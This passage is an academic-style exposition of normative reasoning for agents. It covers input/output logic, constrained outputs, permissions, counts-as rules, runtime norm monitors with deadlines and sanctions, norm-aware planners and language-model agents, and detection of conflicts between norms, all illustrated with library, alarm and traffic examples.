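A more common way out is to separate norms from statements about them. "John ought to leave the room" is true if someone with authority has ordered John to leave, even though the order itself is not true. Deontic logicians can then read Op as a statement about what the norms require. But as Pigozzi and van der Torre point out, the usual semantics for these statements has no norms in it. In standard deontic logic, "John ought to leave the room" is true because he leaves in all the ideal worlds, and the model doesn't include the order.

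In *What is Input/Output Logic?*, Makinson and van der Torre (2007) complain that deontic logicians often work as if nobody had ever distinguished norms from statements. These logicians join norms with "and" and "or" and even negate them with "not", and the possible-worlds approach made the problem worse from the 1960s on.

### Facts in, obligations out

David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre introduced input/output logic in *Input/output logics* (2000). They write a conditional norm as an ordered pair (a, x), where a is the condition and x is what the norm requires when a holds. Both a and x are ordinary formulas, but the pair is not a formula, so it has no truth value and cannot be negated. An unconditional norm has the form (⊤, x), where ⊤ is a tautology, so the condition always holds.

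A normative system is a set N of these pairs. Given a set of facts A, an output operation produces the set out(N, A) of everything that the norms require in that situation. Truth values come back only at this last step:

Ox is true, given N and A, if and only if x is in out(N, A).

This answers Jørgensen's dilemma, because the inferences people draw from norms are real but their conclusions are statements about what the norms require. Makinson and van der Torre compare logic's modest role to that of a "secretarial assistant", which prepares the facts before the norms are applied and then unpacks the results.

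The simplest operation, called simple-minded output, uses two pieces of notation:

- Cn(A) is the set of everything that follows logically from A.
- N(B) is the set of requirements of all the norms in N whose conditions are in B.

out₁(N, A) = Cn(N(Cn(A)))

Suppose that a robot looks after a building under three norms:

- (fire, doors): if the fire alarm sounds, close the fire doors.
- (gas, valve): if the gas alarm sounds, shut the gas valve.
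- (doors ∨ valve, log): if you close the doors or shut the valve, record it in the log.

Both alarms go off, so A contains the single formula fire ∧ gas. The operation works from the inside out:

1. Cn(A) contains "fire" and "gas" as separate formulas, since each follows from A.
2. These match the conditions of the first two norms, so N(Cn(A)) contains "doors" and "valve". The third norm does not apply, because nobody has closed or shut anything yet.
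3. The outer Cn adds whatever follows from these requirements, for example that the robot must not leave both the doors and the valve open.

The output does not contain "fire". The alarm is sounding, but no norm requires it to sound. The best-worlds semantics cannot separate facts from obligations in this way. It makes O(p | p) true for every possible p, because p holds in all of the best worlds where p holds. It therefore implies that if the alarm sounds, it ought to sound.

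*A Reduction of Input/Output Logics to SAT* (Steen, 2025) shows that a norm (a, x) also behaves differently from the material conditional a → x, using the norm (⊤, ¬k), which forbids killing. If somebody has killed, the conditional ⊤ → ¬k contradicts the fact k, and anything follows. In input/output logic, k is a fact and ¬k is an output. They conflict because somebody has broken the norm, and nothing further follows from the conflict.

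Three rules describe exactly which pairs one can derive under out₁:

- Strengthening the input: from (a, x), derive (b, x) whenever b implies a.
- Conjoining outputs: from (a, x) and (a, y), derive (a, x ∧ y).
- Weakening the output: from (a, x), derive (a, y) whenever x implies y.

Strengthening the input lets an agent add facts to a norm's condition, which the best-worlds semantics did not allow. Weakening the output is the earlier closure principle, so it keeps the ban on strangling but also brings back Ross's paradox.

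### Reasoning by cases and chaining

Suppose that the robot's alarm panel is damaged and shows only that at least one alarm is sounding. A is now {fire ∨ gas}. Neither "fire" nor "gas" follows from this, so out₁ gives the robot no instructions (apart from tautologies, which every output contains). Basic output, out₂, adds reasoning by cases:

out₂(N, A) = ⋂{Cn(N(V)) | A ⊆ V, V complete}

A complete set V contains each formula or its negation. (The definition also counts the set of all formulas as complete, to cover contradictory facts.) The operation fills in the missing facts in every possible way, works out the obligations for each completed set, and keeps the obligations that all of them share. Every completed version of the robot's facts includes a fire alarm or a gas alarm, so the output contains "doors ∨ valve". This is weak guidance, since closing the doors satisfies it even when the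 problem is gas. Reasoning by cases is more useful when both cases require the same action. For example, a robot that cannot tell whether it is in a library or an examination hall has to be quiet in either.

Reusable output, out₃, adds chaining, so that an obligation can activate another norm:

out₃(N, A) = ⋂{Cn(N(B)) | A ⊆ B = Cn(B) ⊇ N(B)}

The set B contains the facts, everything that follows from B, and everything the norms require given B. Steen's program computes the result in a loop. It finds the norms whose conditions hold, adds their requirements to the facts, and repeats until no new norm applies. When both alarms sound, the first pass yields "doors" and "valve", and the second yields "log".

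This is deontic detachment, which is as controversial here as it was for conditional obligations. Some would say the robot has nothing to log until it has closed the doors, while others would say it should plan on doing all three. Input/output logic leaves the choice to the designer, who can use an operation with or without chaining.

Reusable basic output, out₄, combines both additions:

out₄(N, A) = ⋂{Cn(N(V)) | A ⊆ V ⊇ N(V), V complete}

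It alone requires the robot to make a log entry when the panel is damaged. Whichever alarm is sounding, the robot must close the doors or shut the valve, and either action requires an entry.

| Operation | Both alarms sound | At least one alarm sounds |
|---|---|---|
| out₁ | doors, valve | nothing |
| out₂ | doors, valve | doors ∨ valve |
| out₃ | doors, valve, log | nothing |
| out₄ | doors, valve, log | doors ∨ valve, log |

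The example adapts one of Steen's, which uses "and" instead of "or" in the third norm's condition. Steen lists the log entry in the bottom right cell, but out₄ would not yield it with "and".

Each operation also has a version that copies the facts into the output. For out₂ and out₄, that version is just classical logic with every norm read as a material conditional, so the approach depends on keeping facts out of the output.

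Steen's program, rio, reduces all these operations to checking whether sets of propositional formulas are satisfiable, which existing software can do quickly. Most earlier work only tested whether a given formula was in the output, but rio computes a finite set of formulas from which the whole output follows. Without such a set, an agent in a new situation would have to guess its obligations and test them one by one, and might miss an important one.

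### Chisholm's norms again

The three norms in Chisholm's example become the pairs (⊤, h), (h, t) and (¬h, ¬t), where h again stands for "Jones helps" and t for "Jones tells them". Jones is not going to help, so A = {¬h}.

None of the operations so far handles this well. Under out₁, the output contains h and ¬t, so Jones ought to help the neighbours without telling them he is coming. Under out₃, the output is contradictory because the obligation to help activates the norm about telling the neighbours.

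In *Constraints for Input/Output Logics* (2001), Makinson and van der Torre adapted a technique from the study of how people revise their beliefs. They remove just enough norms to make the output consistent with the facts. The maxfamily of N and A consists of the largest subsets N′ of N for which out(N′, A) and A are consistent together. "Largest" means that adding back any other norm from N would destroy the consistency. For Jones, the method works as follows:

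1. The full set of norms outputs h, which contradicts the fact ¬h.
2. Every subset that includes (⊤, h) also outputs h, so that norm has to go.
3. The other two norms, (h, t) and (¬h, ¬t), output only ¬t and its consequences, which are consistent with ¬h. They form the only member of the maxfamily.

Jones therefore ought not to tell his neighbours that he is coming, a plain obligation, O¬t, that the best-worlds semantics could not yield. If A does not specify whether Jones goes, no norm has to be removed, and out₃ yields obligations both to help and to tell them. The approach thus allows factual and deontic detachment, and avoids the contradiction by withdrawing conclusions when new facts are added. Pigozzi and van der Torre also check that the three norms are independent, meaning that removing any one of them changes the obligations for some set of facts.

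When the maxfamily has several members, a cautious agent accepts only the obligations that all of them produce:

out∩(N, A) = ⋂{out(N′, A) | N′ in the maxfamily of N and A}

The constrained output no longer contains Jones's obligation to help. In Parent's terms, the obligation has drowned, and a compliance checker that used only the output would miss the violation. But the norm (⊤, h) is still in N, so a program can detect violations separately by searching for any norm (a, x) such that the facts imply both a and ¬x. This suits Won's firefighter, whose duty to help still applies after the last train has gone. The search would also find a violation if bad weather had stopped every train, so a norm meant to excuse people in such cases must include the excuse in its condition.

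The method treats the facts as fixed. Makinson and van der Torre consider a cottage that must not have a fence or a dog, but must have a warning sign if it does have a dog. If there is a dog and the owner cannot get rid of it, an obligation to have no dog is pointless. If the owner can still give the dog away, that obligation is the most useful one in the output and should not be removed.

The wording of the norms also matters more than it should. Suppose the rule for cottages with dogs requires both a fence and a sign. If the general ban is written as one norm, "no fence or dog", having a dog removes the whole ban, and the owner must put up a fence and a sign. If the ban is split into "no fence" and "no dog", the ban on fences survives in one member of the maxfamily and the rule about dogs in another. A cautious owner then only has to put up a sign if there is a fence. The two versions of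 the ban mean the same thing but lead to different obligations. Makinson and van der Torre consider splitting all such norms automatically, but remark that this "looks suspiciously like hacking". Anyone who formalizes a legal code this way has to decide where one norm ends and the next begins, which the drafters may never have considered.

Constraints also make computation harder. In the worst case, Steen's procedure has to test every subset of the norms, and the number of subsets doubles with each norm added.

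### Who may rely on whom

Chaining causes further trouble when the norms apply to different people. Makinson illustrates this with an example credited to Sven Ove Hansson. John owes Peter $1,000. If John owes the money, he must pay it, and if John pays, Peter must give him a receipt:

- (owe, pay)
- (pay, receipt)

The operation out₃ derives "pay" from "owe" alone, and then derives "receipt". But Peter has no duty to write a receipt for money he has not received. Chaining is harmless in another of Makinson's examples, instructions for preparing a manuscript. If the text area is 25 by 15 cm, the main text must be in 12-point type, and if the main text is in 12-point type, the references must be in 10-point type. An author using that text area should conclude that both font sizes are obligatory.

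The difference is that a single author controls both font sizes, whereas John controls the payment and Peter the receipt. Pigozzi and van der Torre build this into their formal definition of a normative multi-agent system, a tuple ⟨Ag, P, c, N⟩:

- Ag is the set of agents.
- P is the set of basic propositions.
- c is a partial function that assigns propositions to the agents who control them. Nobody controls the remaining propositions, such as whether John owes the money.
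- N is the set of norms, each of which requires something that a single agent controls.

The principle is that agents may assume that they will comply with their own norms, but not that others will comply with theirs. The program therefore works out the obligations of each agent separately:

1. It selects the norms whose requirements the agent controls, and discards any whose requirement the facts rule out.
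2. It finds the norms whose conditions follow from the facts together with the obligations already derived for that agent, and adds their requirements.
3. It repeats step 2 until nothing new appears, then combines the results for all agents.

If the only fact is that John owes the money, John must pay. Peter has no obligations, because "pay" is neither a fact nor one of his own obligations. Once John has paid, "pay" becomes a fact and Peter must write the receipt. If John also had to note every payment in his accounts, he could derive that obligation before paying, since he controls both actions.

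A simpler rule that blocked chaining whenever a norm's condition mentions another agent's action would block too much. Suppose one robot packs a parcel, and a second must label any packed parcel and ship any parcel that is packed and labelled. When the first robot has finished packing, the second should derive both of its obligations, because the packing is already a fact and it only has to rely on its own labelling. Pigozzi and van der Torre's procedure gives this result.

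The principle assumes little trust that others will comply. Pigozzi and van der Torre mention the opposite assumption, that everyone complies, which Olde Loohuis associates with living in a responsible world. A designer who has regimented John's payment, so that it cannot fail, could reasonably let Peter rely on it. The procedure also leaves out norms addressed to a group, such as a duty to live together in harmony. Its language has no "or", so it cannot reason by cases.

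### Permissions

The pairs so far state obligations, and prohibitions are obligations not to do something. Permissions are harder to define. In the negative sense, x is permitted if ¬x is not in the output, meaning that the norms do not forbid x. This definition can permit too much. If the only norm is that employed people must pay tax and there are no facts about anyone's employment, out₁ does not forbid being employed and not paying tax, so the combination counts as permitted.

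Positive permission requires a second set of pairs, for explicit permissions. Pigozzi and van der Torre use the permission (adult, vote) to show two ways in which further permissions can follow. An unemployed adult has a static permission to vote, because the explicit permission covers all adults. Unemployed people, with no mention of age, have a dynamic permission to vote, because banning them from voting would take away a right that unemployed adults already have. Dynamic permissions limit what lawmakers can forbid later, which is important in a system whose agents can change the norms while it runs.

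### Turning raw facts into legal ones

A norm applies only if the facts meet its condition, but the condition and the facts are often described in different terms. A statute may require a judge to punish theft, while the evidence is that someone took a phone out of another person's bag. The judge needs a definition of theft, for example taking a movable object from someone else's possession, intending to own it, without consent or other legal authority. "Movable object" and "possession" are defined in turn, and so on until the terms describe ordinary facts.

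These definitions are constitutive norms, like the counts-as rules in the simulated railway station. John Searle's standard example is chess, which would not exist without its rules. Like other norms, constitutive norms are neither true nor false, but they do not require anyone to do anything.

In input/output logic, they form a separate set C of pairs, which the system applies to the facts first. The ordinary norms then receive both the raw facts and the institutional facts derived from them:

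obligations = out(N, A ∪ out(C, A))

The intermediate terms can greatly reduce the number of rules needed. Lars Lindahl and Jan Odelstad use the example of ownership. Suppose there are ten ways to become the owner of something, such as buying, finding or making it, and ownership has eight legal consequences. Connecting each way directly to each consequence takes 80 rules. With "owner" in between, 18 are enough. Adding an eleventh way then takes one new rule instead of eight.

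Constitutive norms also allow a court to avoid a conflict without rewriting a statute. Pigozzi and van der Torre describe a case in which a statute banned dogs from certain premises, while a higher principle protected blind people from having to give up their guide dogs. A judge could not add an exception to the statute, but could decide that its word "dog" did not include guide dogs. In the formal version, the ban applies to "dog" as a legal term, and under a constitutive norm, an actual dog counts as a "dog" only if it is not a guide dog.

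Logicians have not agreed on the rules for "counts as". Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot are inclined to accept transitivity, but others have criticised it. Under transitivity, if x counts as y and y counts as z, then x counts as z. Guido Governatori and Antonino Rotolo allow exceptions to block the step from x to y. It is also unclear how "x counts as y" differs from an ordinary classification, "x is a y". A robot in a library may involve both, because the robot has to recognise a room full of shelves and desks, and the institution has to treat that room as a library.

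### Time, facts and strength

A pair (a, x) does not specify when to do x. Makinson notes that real norms nearly always imply that something should happen eventually, at once or within a short time. Chaining can go wrong if the norms in the chain have different time limits. In the receipt example, "pay" stays in the output after John has paid, for as long as "owe" stays among the facts, because the operation does not record which obligations an agent has met. Handling deadlines and expiry requires additional mechanisms around the logic.

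The set A also has to come from outside the logic. The ethical reasoner that Benzmüller and colleagues propose gets its norms and data from other components. A smart home can check whether it complies with data protection law only if it has a description of the current situation. If a robot mistakes a bookshop for a library, input/output logic will correctly derive the obligations for a library, even though they don't apply in the bookshop. Reasoning by cases helps when the robot knows that it is in one place or the other, but A cannot express that the robot is probably in the library.

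Finally, the basic method treats all the pairs in N equally, so it does not favour more specific norms. In Horty's example about table manners, the maxfamily has two members when asparagus is served. Both contain the napkin norm, but one also contains the general norm against eating with fingers, and the other contains the asparagus norm. A cautious diner concludes only that the napkin belongs on the lap, although to a person the more specific asparagus norm obviously takes precedence.

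Several extensions address this. Parent's system, which uses two rankings of worlds, gives priority to the specific norm, and Parent shows how to translate the deontic part of the system into constrained input/output logic. Steen's framework lets a designer rank the norms themselves and keep only the preferred members of the maxfamily. The designer still has to supply the ranking, and it gives only an order. It can place the ban on phone calls in a library above the duty to answer, but it cannot express that readers mind a whispered call much less than a shouted one.

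## How a running system activates, tracks and ends a norm

Input/output logic leaves deadlines, expiry and fulfilment tracking to other parts of the system. To handle them, a running system stores each norm as a structured record and creates a norm instance each time an event or fact activates the norm.

### The norm record

Viana, Lucena and Alencar (2021), in *Towards an Adaptive and Normative Multi-Agent System Metamodel and Language*, list the usual properties of a norm: its deontic type, its addressee, the conditions that activate it and end it, the state it regulates, and any rewards and punishments. Many systems add a deadline. For a library loan, the record might look like this:

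| Field | Library loan |
|---|---|
| Deontic type | Obligation |
| Addressee | Any member |
| Activation condition | The member borrows a book |
| Required action | The member returns that book |
| Deadline | 14 days after the loan |
| Expiry condition | The library writes the book off |
| Sanction | A five-euro fine |
| Reward | None |

The record contains no names or dates because it has to cover every loan. A member who misses the deadline violates the norm, but if the expiry condition becomes true, the obligation ends without being fulfilled or violated.

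ADICO, a common format that Winikoff, Dignum and colleagues use in *Engineering norm-aware BDI agents*, divides the norm differently, into five parts: attributes, deontic, aim, condition and "or else". In their example, a passenger (attributes) must (deontic) have a valid ticket (aim) when riding public transport (condition), or else pay a fine. ADICO has no separate place for a deadline. The "or else" part is usually another norm, which can have an "or else" of its own, and the chain ends with a punishment that the authorities can force on the violator.

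### From an event to an obligation

The part of the system that compares the agents' behaviour with the norms is called a monitor. Suppose Ben borrows a novel on 5 March. The monitor then goes through these steps:

1. It matches the event against the activation conditions of all the norms in force. "Ben borrows the novel on 5 March" fits the pattern "member M borrows book B on day T".
2. It binds the variables, so M is Ben, B is the novel and T is 5 March.
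3. It creates a norm instance with these values, calculates the deadline and marks the instance as active. Ben must now return the novel by 19 March.
4. It compares later events with the instance. If Ben returns the novel in time, he fulfils the obligation. If the deadline passes first, he violates it, and if the library writes the novel off, the instance expires.
5. It applies any sanction or reward.

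Step 4 requires a clock because missing a deadline is a violation with no action for the monitor to detect. The monitor has to treat the end of 19 March as an event.

In *Distributed Norm Management in Regulated Multi-Agent Systems* (Gaertner, Garcia-Camino and colleagues, 2007), a rule fires once for each set of variable values that matches the current state. If three members borrow books on the same morning, the monitor creates three instances. The events are messages between agents in an online marketplace, and a rule's condition can also include existing obligations. For example, when a client who is obliged to report a payment does so, a rule obliges the warehouse manager to report the delivery.

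Some programming languages have such a monitor built in. Alechina, Bassiliades and colleagues (2013), in *Computational Models for Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, describe the language 2OPL, whose interpreter checks the agents' actions and messages in a continuous loop.

### Two loans and a fine

Suppose another member, Ana, borrowed an atlas three days before Ben borrowed the novel. A second library norm requires a member who misses a return deadline to pay five euros within 30 days.

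| Date | Event | Ana's return | Ben's return | Ben's fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March | Ana borrows the atlas | Active, due 16 March | | |
| 5 March | Ben borrows the novel | Active | Active, due 19 March | |
| 12 March | Ana returns the atlas | Fulfilled | Active | |
| 19 March | The day ends | | Violated | Active, due 18 April |
| 24 March | Ben returns the novel | | Closed as late | Active |
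| 26 March | Ben pays five euros | | | Fulfilled |

The two norms have produced three instances. Ben's violation activates the norm about fines, so the fine is a contrary-to-duty obligation. His obligation to return the novel continues after 19 March, so the monitor keeps that instance open until he returns it.

If a system stored only the propositions "borrowed" and "returned", without separate instances, "returned" would become true when Ana returned her book on 12 March, and Ben would appear to have met his obligation while he still had the novel at home. Alechina and colleagues describe this difficulty with CL, a logical language for contracts. CL can easily express that if someone borrows a book, a book should eventually be returned, but the correct version for several books is "pretty involved".

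Panagiotidi (2014), in *Introducing Norms into Practical Reasoning Agents*, treats a norm as a template for any number of instances and counts the norm as fulfilled only if every instance is. Because Ben returned his novel late, the loan norm is not fulfilled, even if every other book came back on time. A librarian would probably rather know what share of loans are late, and could calculate that from the same instances.

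Norms themselves also begin and end. In Panagiotidi's scheme, a norm that the authorities are removing is first "in transition", which means that it can no longer create instances but the system still tracks the existing ones. If the library had abolished the loan norm on 10 March, Ana and Ben would still have had to return their books. Once the last instance has closed, the system can mark the norm as deleted and keep only its history.

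### Norms triggered by actions

A planning agent needs to know about violations before they happen. In *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)*, Shams, De Vos and colleagues (2017) give such an agent norms with five parts:

⟨type, triggering action, target action, deadline, penalty⟩

Their example is an agent that plans the response to an earthquake, under two norms:

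- ⟨f, detectShock, buildShelter, 3, 5⟩ forbids building a shelter within 3 time units of detecting a shock, with a penalty of 5.
- ⟨o, detectPoison, stopWater, 2, 10⟩ requires the agent to stop the water supply within 2 time units of detecting poison, with a penalty of 10.

Each time the agent performs the triggering action, it creates a new instance with its own deadline:

instance deadline = start of the triggering action + its duration + the norm's deadline

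If the agent starts detecting a shock at time 3 and detection takes 1 unit, the deadline is 3 + 1 + 3 = 7. The agent violates the norm if it starts to build at time 4, 5 or 6, but not at 7.

Since actions take time, the designer also has to decide whether the target action must finish before the deadline or only start before it. An agent that has to block a road within 5 time units should finish by then, because the road stays open until the action ends. If a norm forbids blocking the road before the deadline, and again only a finished action counts, the agent may start before the deadline as long as it finishes afterwards.

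The agent judges a plan by adding the values of the goals it achieves and subtracting the penalties for the norms it violates. Running a hospital is worth 25 and setting up a survivors' camp is worth 18. A plan that achieves both but builds the shelter too early incurs a penalty of 5, so it is worth 25 + 18 − 5 = 38, while a plan that abandons the camp to avoid the violation is worth 25. The agent will break the norm unless it finds a plan that builds the shelter later.

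This compact format cannot express everything a library needs. Only an action can trigger a norm, so the format cannot directly express a norm that applies for as long as somebody is in the building. It also has no variables for people or objects, so every book would need its own borrowing action, returning action and norm. A penalty lowers the value of the plan but does not create a new obligation, such as Ben's duty to pay within 30 days.

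Another limitation is that one action can fulfil several instances of a norm. If the agent detects poison twice in quick succession, stopping the water once may satisfy both instances. That makes sense for water, but a driver who owes two tolls should have to pay twice. Translating a norm from English into a formula can also change its meaning. Shams and colleagues first describe the water norm as a duty to stop distribution for 2 time units. In the formula, the 2 is a deadline for stopping, and the norm does not specify how long the water must stay off.

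### Norms triggered by described events

Fornara, Roshankish and Colombetti (2021), in *A Framework for Automatic Monitoring of Norms that regulate Time Constrained Actions*, describe events in more detail. Their model, T-NORM, uses the web ontology language OWL 2, a standard language for defining classes of things and the relations between them. One of their norms concerns central Milan, where anyone who drives into the restricted traffic area between 7 a.m. and 7 p.m. must pay 6 euros within 24 hours. In outline, the norm works like this:

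- ON an entry into the area, WHERE the vehicle has an owner and the time is between 7 a.m. and 7 p.m.
- THEN compute a deadline 24 hours later and create an instance with the owner as debtor.
- ON a payment of 6 euros to Milan for that entry, BEFORE the deadline, record a fulfilment.
- ELSE record a violation.

The payment has to be for a particular entry, so a driver who enters twice must pay twice.

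In T-NORM, the designer specifies what happens when somebody performs the regulated action in time, instead of labelling the norm an obligation or a prohibition. The norm works as an obligation if the result is a fulfilment, and as a prohibition if it is a violation. Fornara and colleagues do not reduce prohibitions to obligations to refrain, because a single act can fulfil an obligation, but no single instance of refraining fulfils a prohibition. One of their prohibitions forbids Italian libraries to lend a DVD until two years after its release. Each new DVD creates one instance of this norm, which covers every library user, and any number of loans can violate it.

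OWL also lets the monitor draw inferences about actions. If the ontology states that playing an audio file is one way of using it, a ban on using the file also covers playing it. But OWL makes an open-world assumption, under which a missing record does not show that something is false. An OWL reasoner therefore cannot infer that a driver has not paid just because there is no record of payment.

Fornara and colleagues solve this by alternating between two programs. Whenever an event arrives, the OWL reasoner classifies it, and then if-then rules update the norm instances. Each norm becomes three rules, one to create the instance, one to respond to the regulated action and one to respond to a missed deadline.

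The model also has a good treatment of exceptions. The designer writes them separately, so nobody has to edit a norm while agents may be reasoning about it. An exception can act at different points:

- Ambulances do not have to pay in Milan, so an ambulance's entry creates no instance.
- Schoolteachers may borrow new DVDs. The ban still comes into force for each DVD, but a loan to a teacher does not count as a violation.
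- Someone who tests positive for Covid-19 must stay at home for 15 days, but may leave if the house catches fire. The fire is an outside event that suspends the ban.

T-NORM would detect that Ben's novel was late, but Fornara and colleagues left sanctions for later work. They also assume that whoever performs the regulated action is responsible for it, which is not always true in law, for example when that person is a child. They tested the model with a Java prototype and translated the example norms into rules by hand.

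### Norms as limits on a whole plan

Panagiotidi writes norms as conditions on a sequence of states, using linear temporal logic. This logic has operators for "always" (G), "eventually" (F) and "until" (U). Each norm has an activating condition A, a maintenance condition M that must hold while the norm is active, a discharge condition D that ends it, a repair condition R and a time limit t for the repair. Without the variables, a plan satisfies a norm if it makes this formula true:

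G¬A ∨ [¬A U (A ∧ (M U D))] ∨ [¬A U (A ∧ (M U (¬M ∧ F≤t R)))]

The three parts correspond to three acceptable histories:

- A never happens, so the norm never becomes active.
- A happens, and M then holds until D.
- A happens and M later fails, but R follows within t steps.

For Ben's loan, A is that he has the novel on loan, M is that the due date has not passed, D is that he has returned the novel, and R is that he has returned it and paid the fine. If he does neither in time, the instance ends as "failed". The formula covers both the original duty and how to make up for breaking it. Because the conditions describe states, a norm can also apply throughout an activity, as a speed limit does while somebody is driving.

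Linear temporal logic cannot express a loop between two different states. This rules out the life cycle that Panagiotidi would have preferred, in which an instance becomes active again after the agent repairs a violation. A violated instance can only end as repaired or failed. If a driver runs a second red light before paying the fine for the first, the system therefore records only one violation, unless it creates another instance.

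PDDL 3.0, a standard language for planning problems, has no "until" operator and cannot express a norm that starts and ends several times within one plan. Panagiotidi instead used the planner TLPLAN and changed it to treat the end of the plan as the end of time. Without that change, a plan could postpone a fine forever and still count as one in which the agent eventually pays.

In the test case, a courier in Barcelona had to deliver two pizzas on time, obey the speed limit and not drive the wrong way down one-way streets. With 35 minutes for one delivery and 29 for the other, the planner found a route with no violations. With 17 and 9 minutes, it sent the courier the wrong way down a street and included the fine in the plan. When the time limits were 8 and 14.5 minutes and fines counted three times as much as before, it planned for late delivery.

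Many of these searches involved more than 100,000 states. Some took up to five minutes and others never finished, so Panagiotidi had to run the planner on subsets of the norms and compare the plans by hand. A later version, which builds the norms into the description of the planning problem, removed this bottleneck.

van Riemsdijk, Dennis and colleagues (2015), in *A Semantic Framework for Socially Adaptive Agents*, avoid searching through whole plans. They break each temporal formula into rules that connect one step to the next. For example, a rescue robot that enters a room must message the other agents before it leaves. Until it has sent the message, the rules keep a "waiting" marker switched on, and while the marker is on the robot may not leave. Checking one step at a time takes little computation and suits agents that run indefinitely. But the robot may walk into a conflict that it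 would have seen by looking ahead, and the rules cannot express that something must happen at some unspecified time in the future.

| | Shams and colleagues | Fornara and colleagues | Panagiotidi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main use | Planning | Monitoring | Planning |
| Trigger | One of the agent's own actions | An event that meets certain conditions | A state |
| Several books | A separate norm for each book | One norm with variables | One norm with variables |
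| Exceptions | None | Written separately from the norm | Only as part of the norm's conditions |
| After a violation | The plan loses value | The system records it | The agent must repair it within a time limit |

The two planners also treat sanctions differently. Shams and colleagues' agent can break a norm, accept the loss of value and do nothing more. Panagiotidi's planner rejects any plan that leaves a violation unrepaired, so a plan that incurs a fine must also include paying it.

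### A fixed vocabulary of triggers

In all these systems, the designer decides in advance what can trigger a norm. Shams and colleagues assume that the agent has complete knowledge of the available actions. Fornara and colleagues' system needs an ontology with a class for entering a restricted traffic area, and Panagiotidi's needs predicates for streets, vehicles and deliveries. In Gaertner and colleagues' marketplace, agents can write only messages of a set form, with content from a shared language.

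A monitor cannot react to anything outside this vocabulary. If Ben's neighbour pushes the novel through the library's letterbox, whether Ben has returned it depends on how the designer defined "return". OWL reasoning can infer one described action from another, but only if somebody has entered the implication. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues also require basic terms to be logically independent, so a designer can't include both "not smoking" and "refraining from smoking" as separate terms, although people switch between such phrases without noticing.

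Winikoff and colleagues have the designer do the matching before the program runs. They work with belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents, which choose from a library of ready-made plans according to their beliefs and goals. For the norm about train tickets, the designer writes three small plans: buy a ticket, travel without one, or do nothing because the norm does not apply. The designer then links these plans to the agent's existing travel plan at the point where the norm becomes relevant. The link can go at the start of the journey if tickets are available online, but it has to come later if they are sold only at the station.

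This works on unmodified BDI platforms, and the agent can decide to buy a ticket, risk the fine or drive instead. But the norm has an effect only where the designer has added a link. Bans on states, such as being on a train without a ticket, are also difficult, because BDI platforms do not check which states a plan will lead to. Winikoff and colleagues suggest instead banning the action of boarding without a ticket, which they admit is not quite the same.

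### Agents built on language models

Language models can work without the fixed vocabulary because they can read a norm in ordinary words. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) contrasts the explicit rules, monitors and fines of classic multi-agent systems with newer agents, whose norms are part of their training and their system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). The model itself then has to determine whether a norm applies, because no separate program matches events against conditions.

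*Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) studies agents of this kind that compete for a limited reward. Their prompts contain norms such as "do not post toxic content", and the formal model assumes an oracle that reads an agent's transcript and returns 1 if the agent has violated the norms and 0 otherwise. The agents report one another's violations, and any agent the system removes receives no further reward. The simplest mechanism removes any agent that another agent reports, which seems risky when the agents are rivals, so the paper also explores more robust mechanisms.

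Nobody has to list every toxic phrase in advance, which is a clear advantage over a fixed vocabulary. But a single verdict on a transcript gives much less information than a set of norm instances. If an agent had borrowed five books, a verdict of 1 would not show which was late or when the fine was due.

Other projects keep explicit norms in software outside the language model. *Springdrift* (2026) describes software that runs language-model agents under norms that a human operator writes and the agent cannot change. Each norm has a level of importance, from aesthetic up to legal and ethical, and a strength (required, advisable or indifferent). In one example, a user asks the agent to send a client a report that the operator has not reviewed. The system compares the request with the norms, finds that a legal requirement outranks it and returns the verdict "prohibited". These norms have no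 activation condition or deadline of their own, so the system can rule on a request but cannot track an obligation until it falls due.

*Towards autonomous normative multi-agent systems for Human-AI software engineering teams* (2025) proposes something closer to a traditional monitor. BDI agents would work alongside human programmers, and each agent would have a component that discards plans that break a norm, watches the agent's actions and checks any text or code that a language model produces. For example, an agent might follow a permitted plan to log system events but also record users' IP addresses because a library is badly configured. The monitor would detect that this breaks a privacy norm and immediately remove the addresses from the log.

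A language model can also write the norm record. *Grounded Normative Rule Generation with Structured Search* (2026) prompts a model to turn a general goal into a norm for a simulated society. The model must specify a trigger (an event, a time or a state), the required and forbidden actions, a way to enforce the norm and a way to appeal. This could spare designers much of the manual encoding that *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) describes as a requirement of symbolic approaches. But the prompt also lists the roles, scenes, objects, actions and observable facts that the simulation recognises, so the designer still determines what a norm can refer to.

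## How an agent acts when active norms conflict

When several norms are active at once, an agent may be unable to obey them all. Santos, Zahn and colleagues, in *Detection and Resolution of Normative Conflicts in Multi-agent Systems*, define a conflict between norms as a situation in which fulfilling one norm violates another. Suppose that a robot brings books and other items to the study rooms of a library under two norms:

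- The quiet rule, which the library's director issued in January, forbids deliveries to rooms 1 to 10 between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m.
- The delivery rule, which the front desk issued in March, requires the robot to deliver any item that a reader in rooms 5 to 20 requests.

At 10 a.m. a reader in room 7 requests a book, and the robot will break a rule whatever it does. There would be no conflict if the request came at 6 p.m., when the quiet rule is not active, or from room 15, which the rule does not cover.

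### Detecting a conflict

Vasconcelos, Kollingbaum and Norman published a detection method in 2009. Applied to the library, it has three steps:

1. Find two norms for the same agent, one of which forbids an action that the other requires or permits. Here the action is deliver(R), where R is the room.
2. Intersect their ranges. The quiet rule covers 1 ≤ R ≤ 10 and the delivery rule covers 5 ≤ R ≤ 20, so they overlap where 5 ≤ R ≤ 10.
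3. Compare the periods in which the norms are active. These overlap if a request is open at any time between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m.

An agent can sometimes satisfy both an obligation and a prohibition that overlap. In one example, an agent on a rescue mission must place a sensor where x is between 10 and 50 and y is between 5 and 45, but must not place it where x is between 5 and 60 and y is between 15 and 40. The two areas overlap where x is between 10 and 50 and y is between 15 and 40. If any position in the required area will do, the agent can satisfy both norms by choosing y = 10.

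A clash between a prohibition and a permission is also milder than one between a prohibition and an obligation, since the agent can choose not to use the permission. Some researchers call the milder case an "inconsistency" and the more serious one a "conflict", while others reverse the terms.

Conflicts are harder to find when the norms mention different actions. If a third norm forbids opening doors during quiet hours, it conflicts with the delivery rule only because delivering a book involves opening a door. A program can detect this if somebody has told it how the actions are related. Santos and colleagues found that every method they surveyed relies on the designer for this information. They also found that all the methods for detecting conflicts compare norms two at a time. Suppose the robot must deliver a book upstairs, must not use the lift and must not use the ramp, and there is no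 other way up. The robot can obey any two of these norms but not all three, so comparing pairs would miss the conflict.

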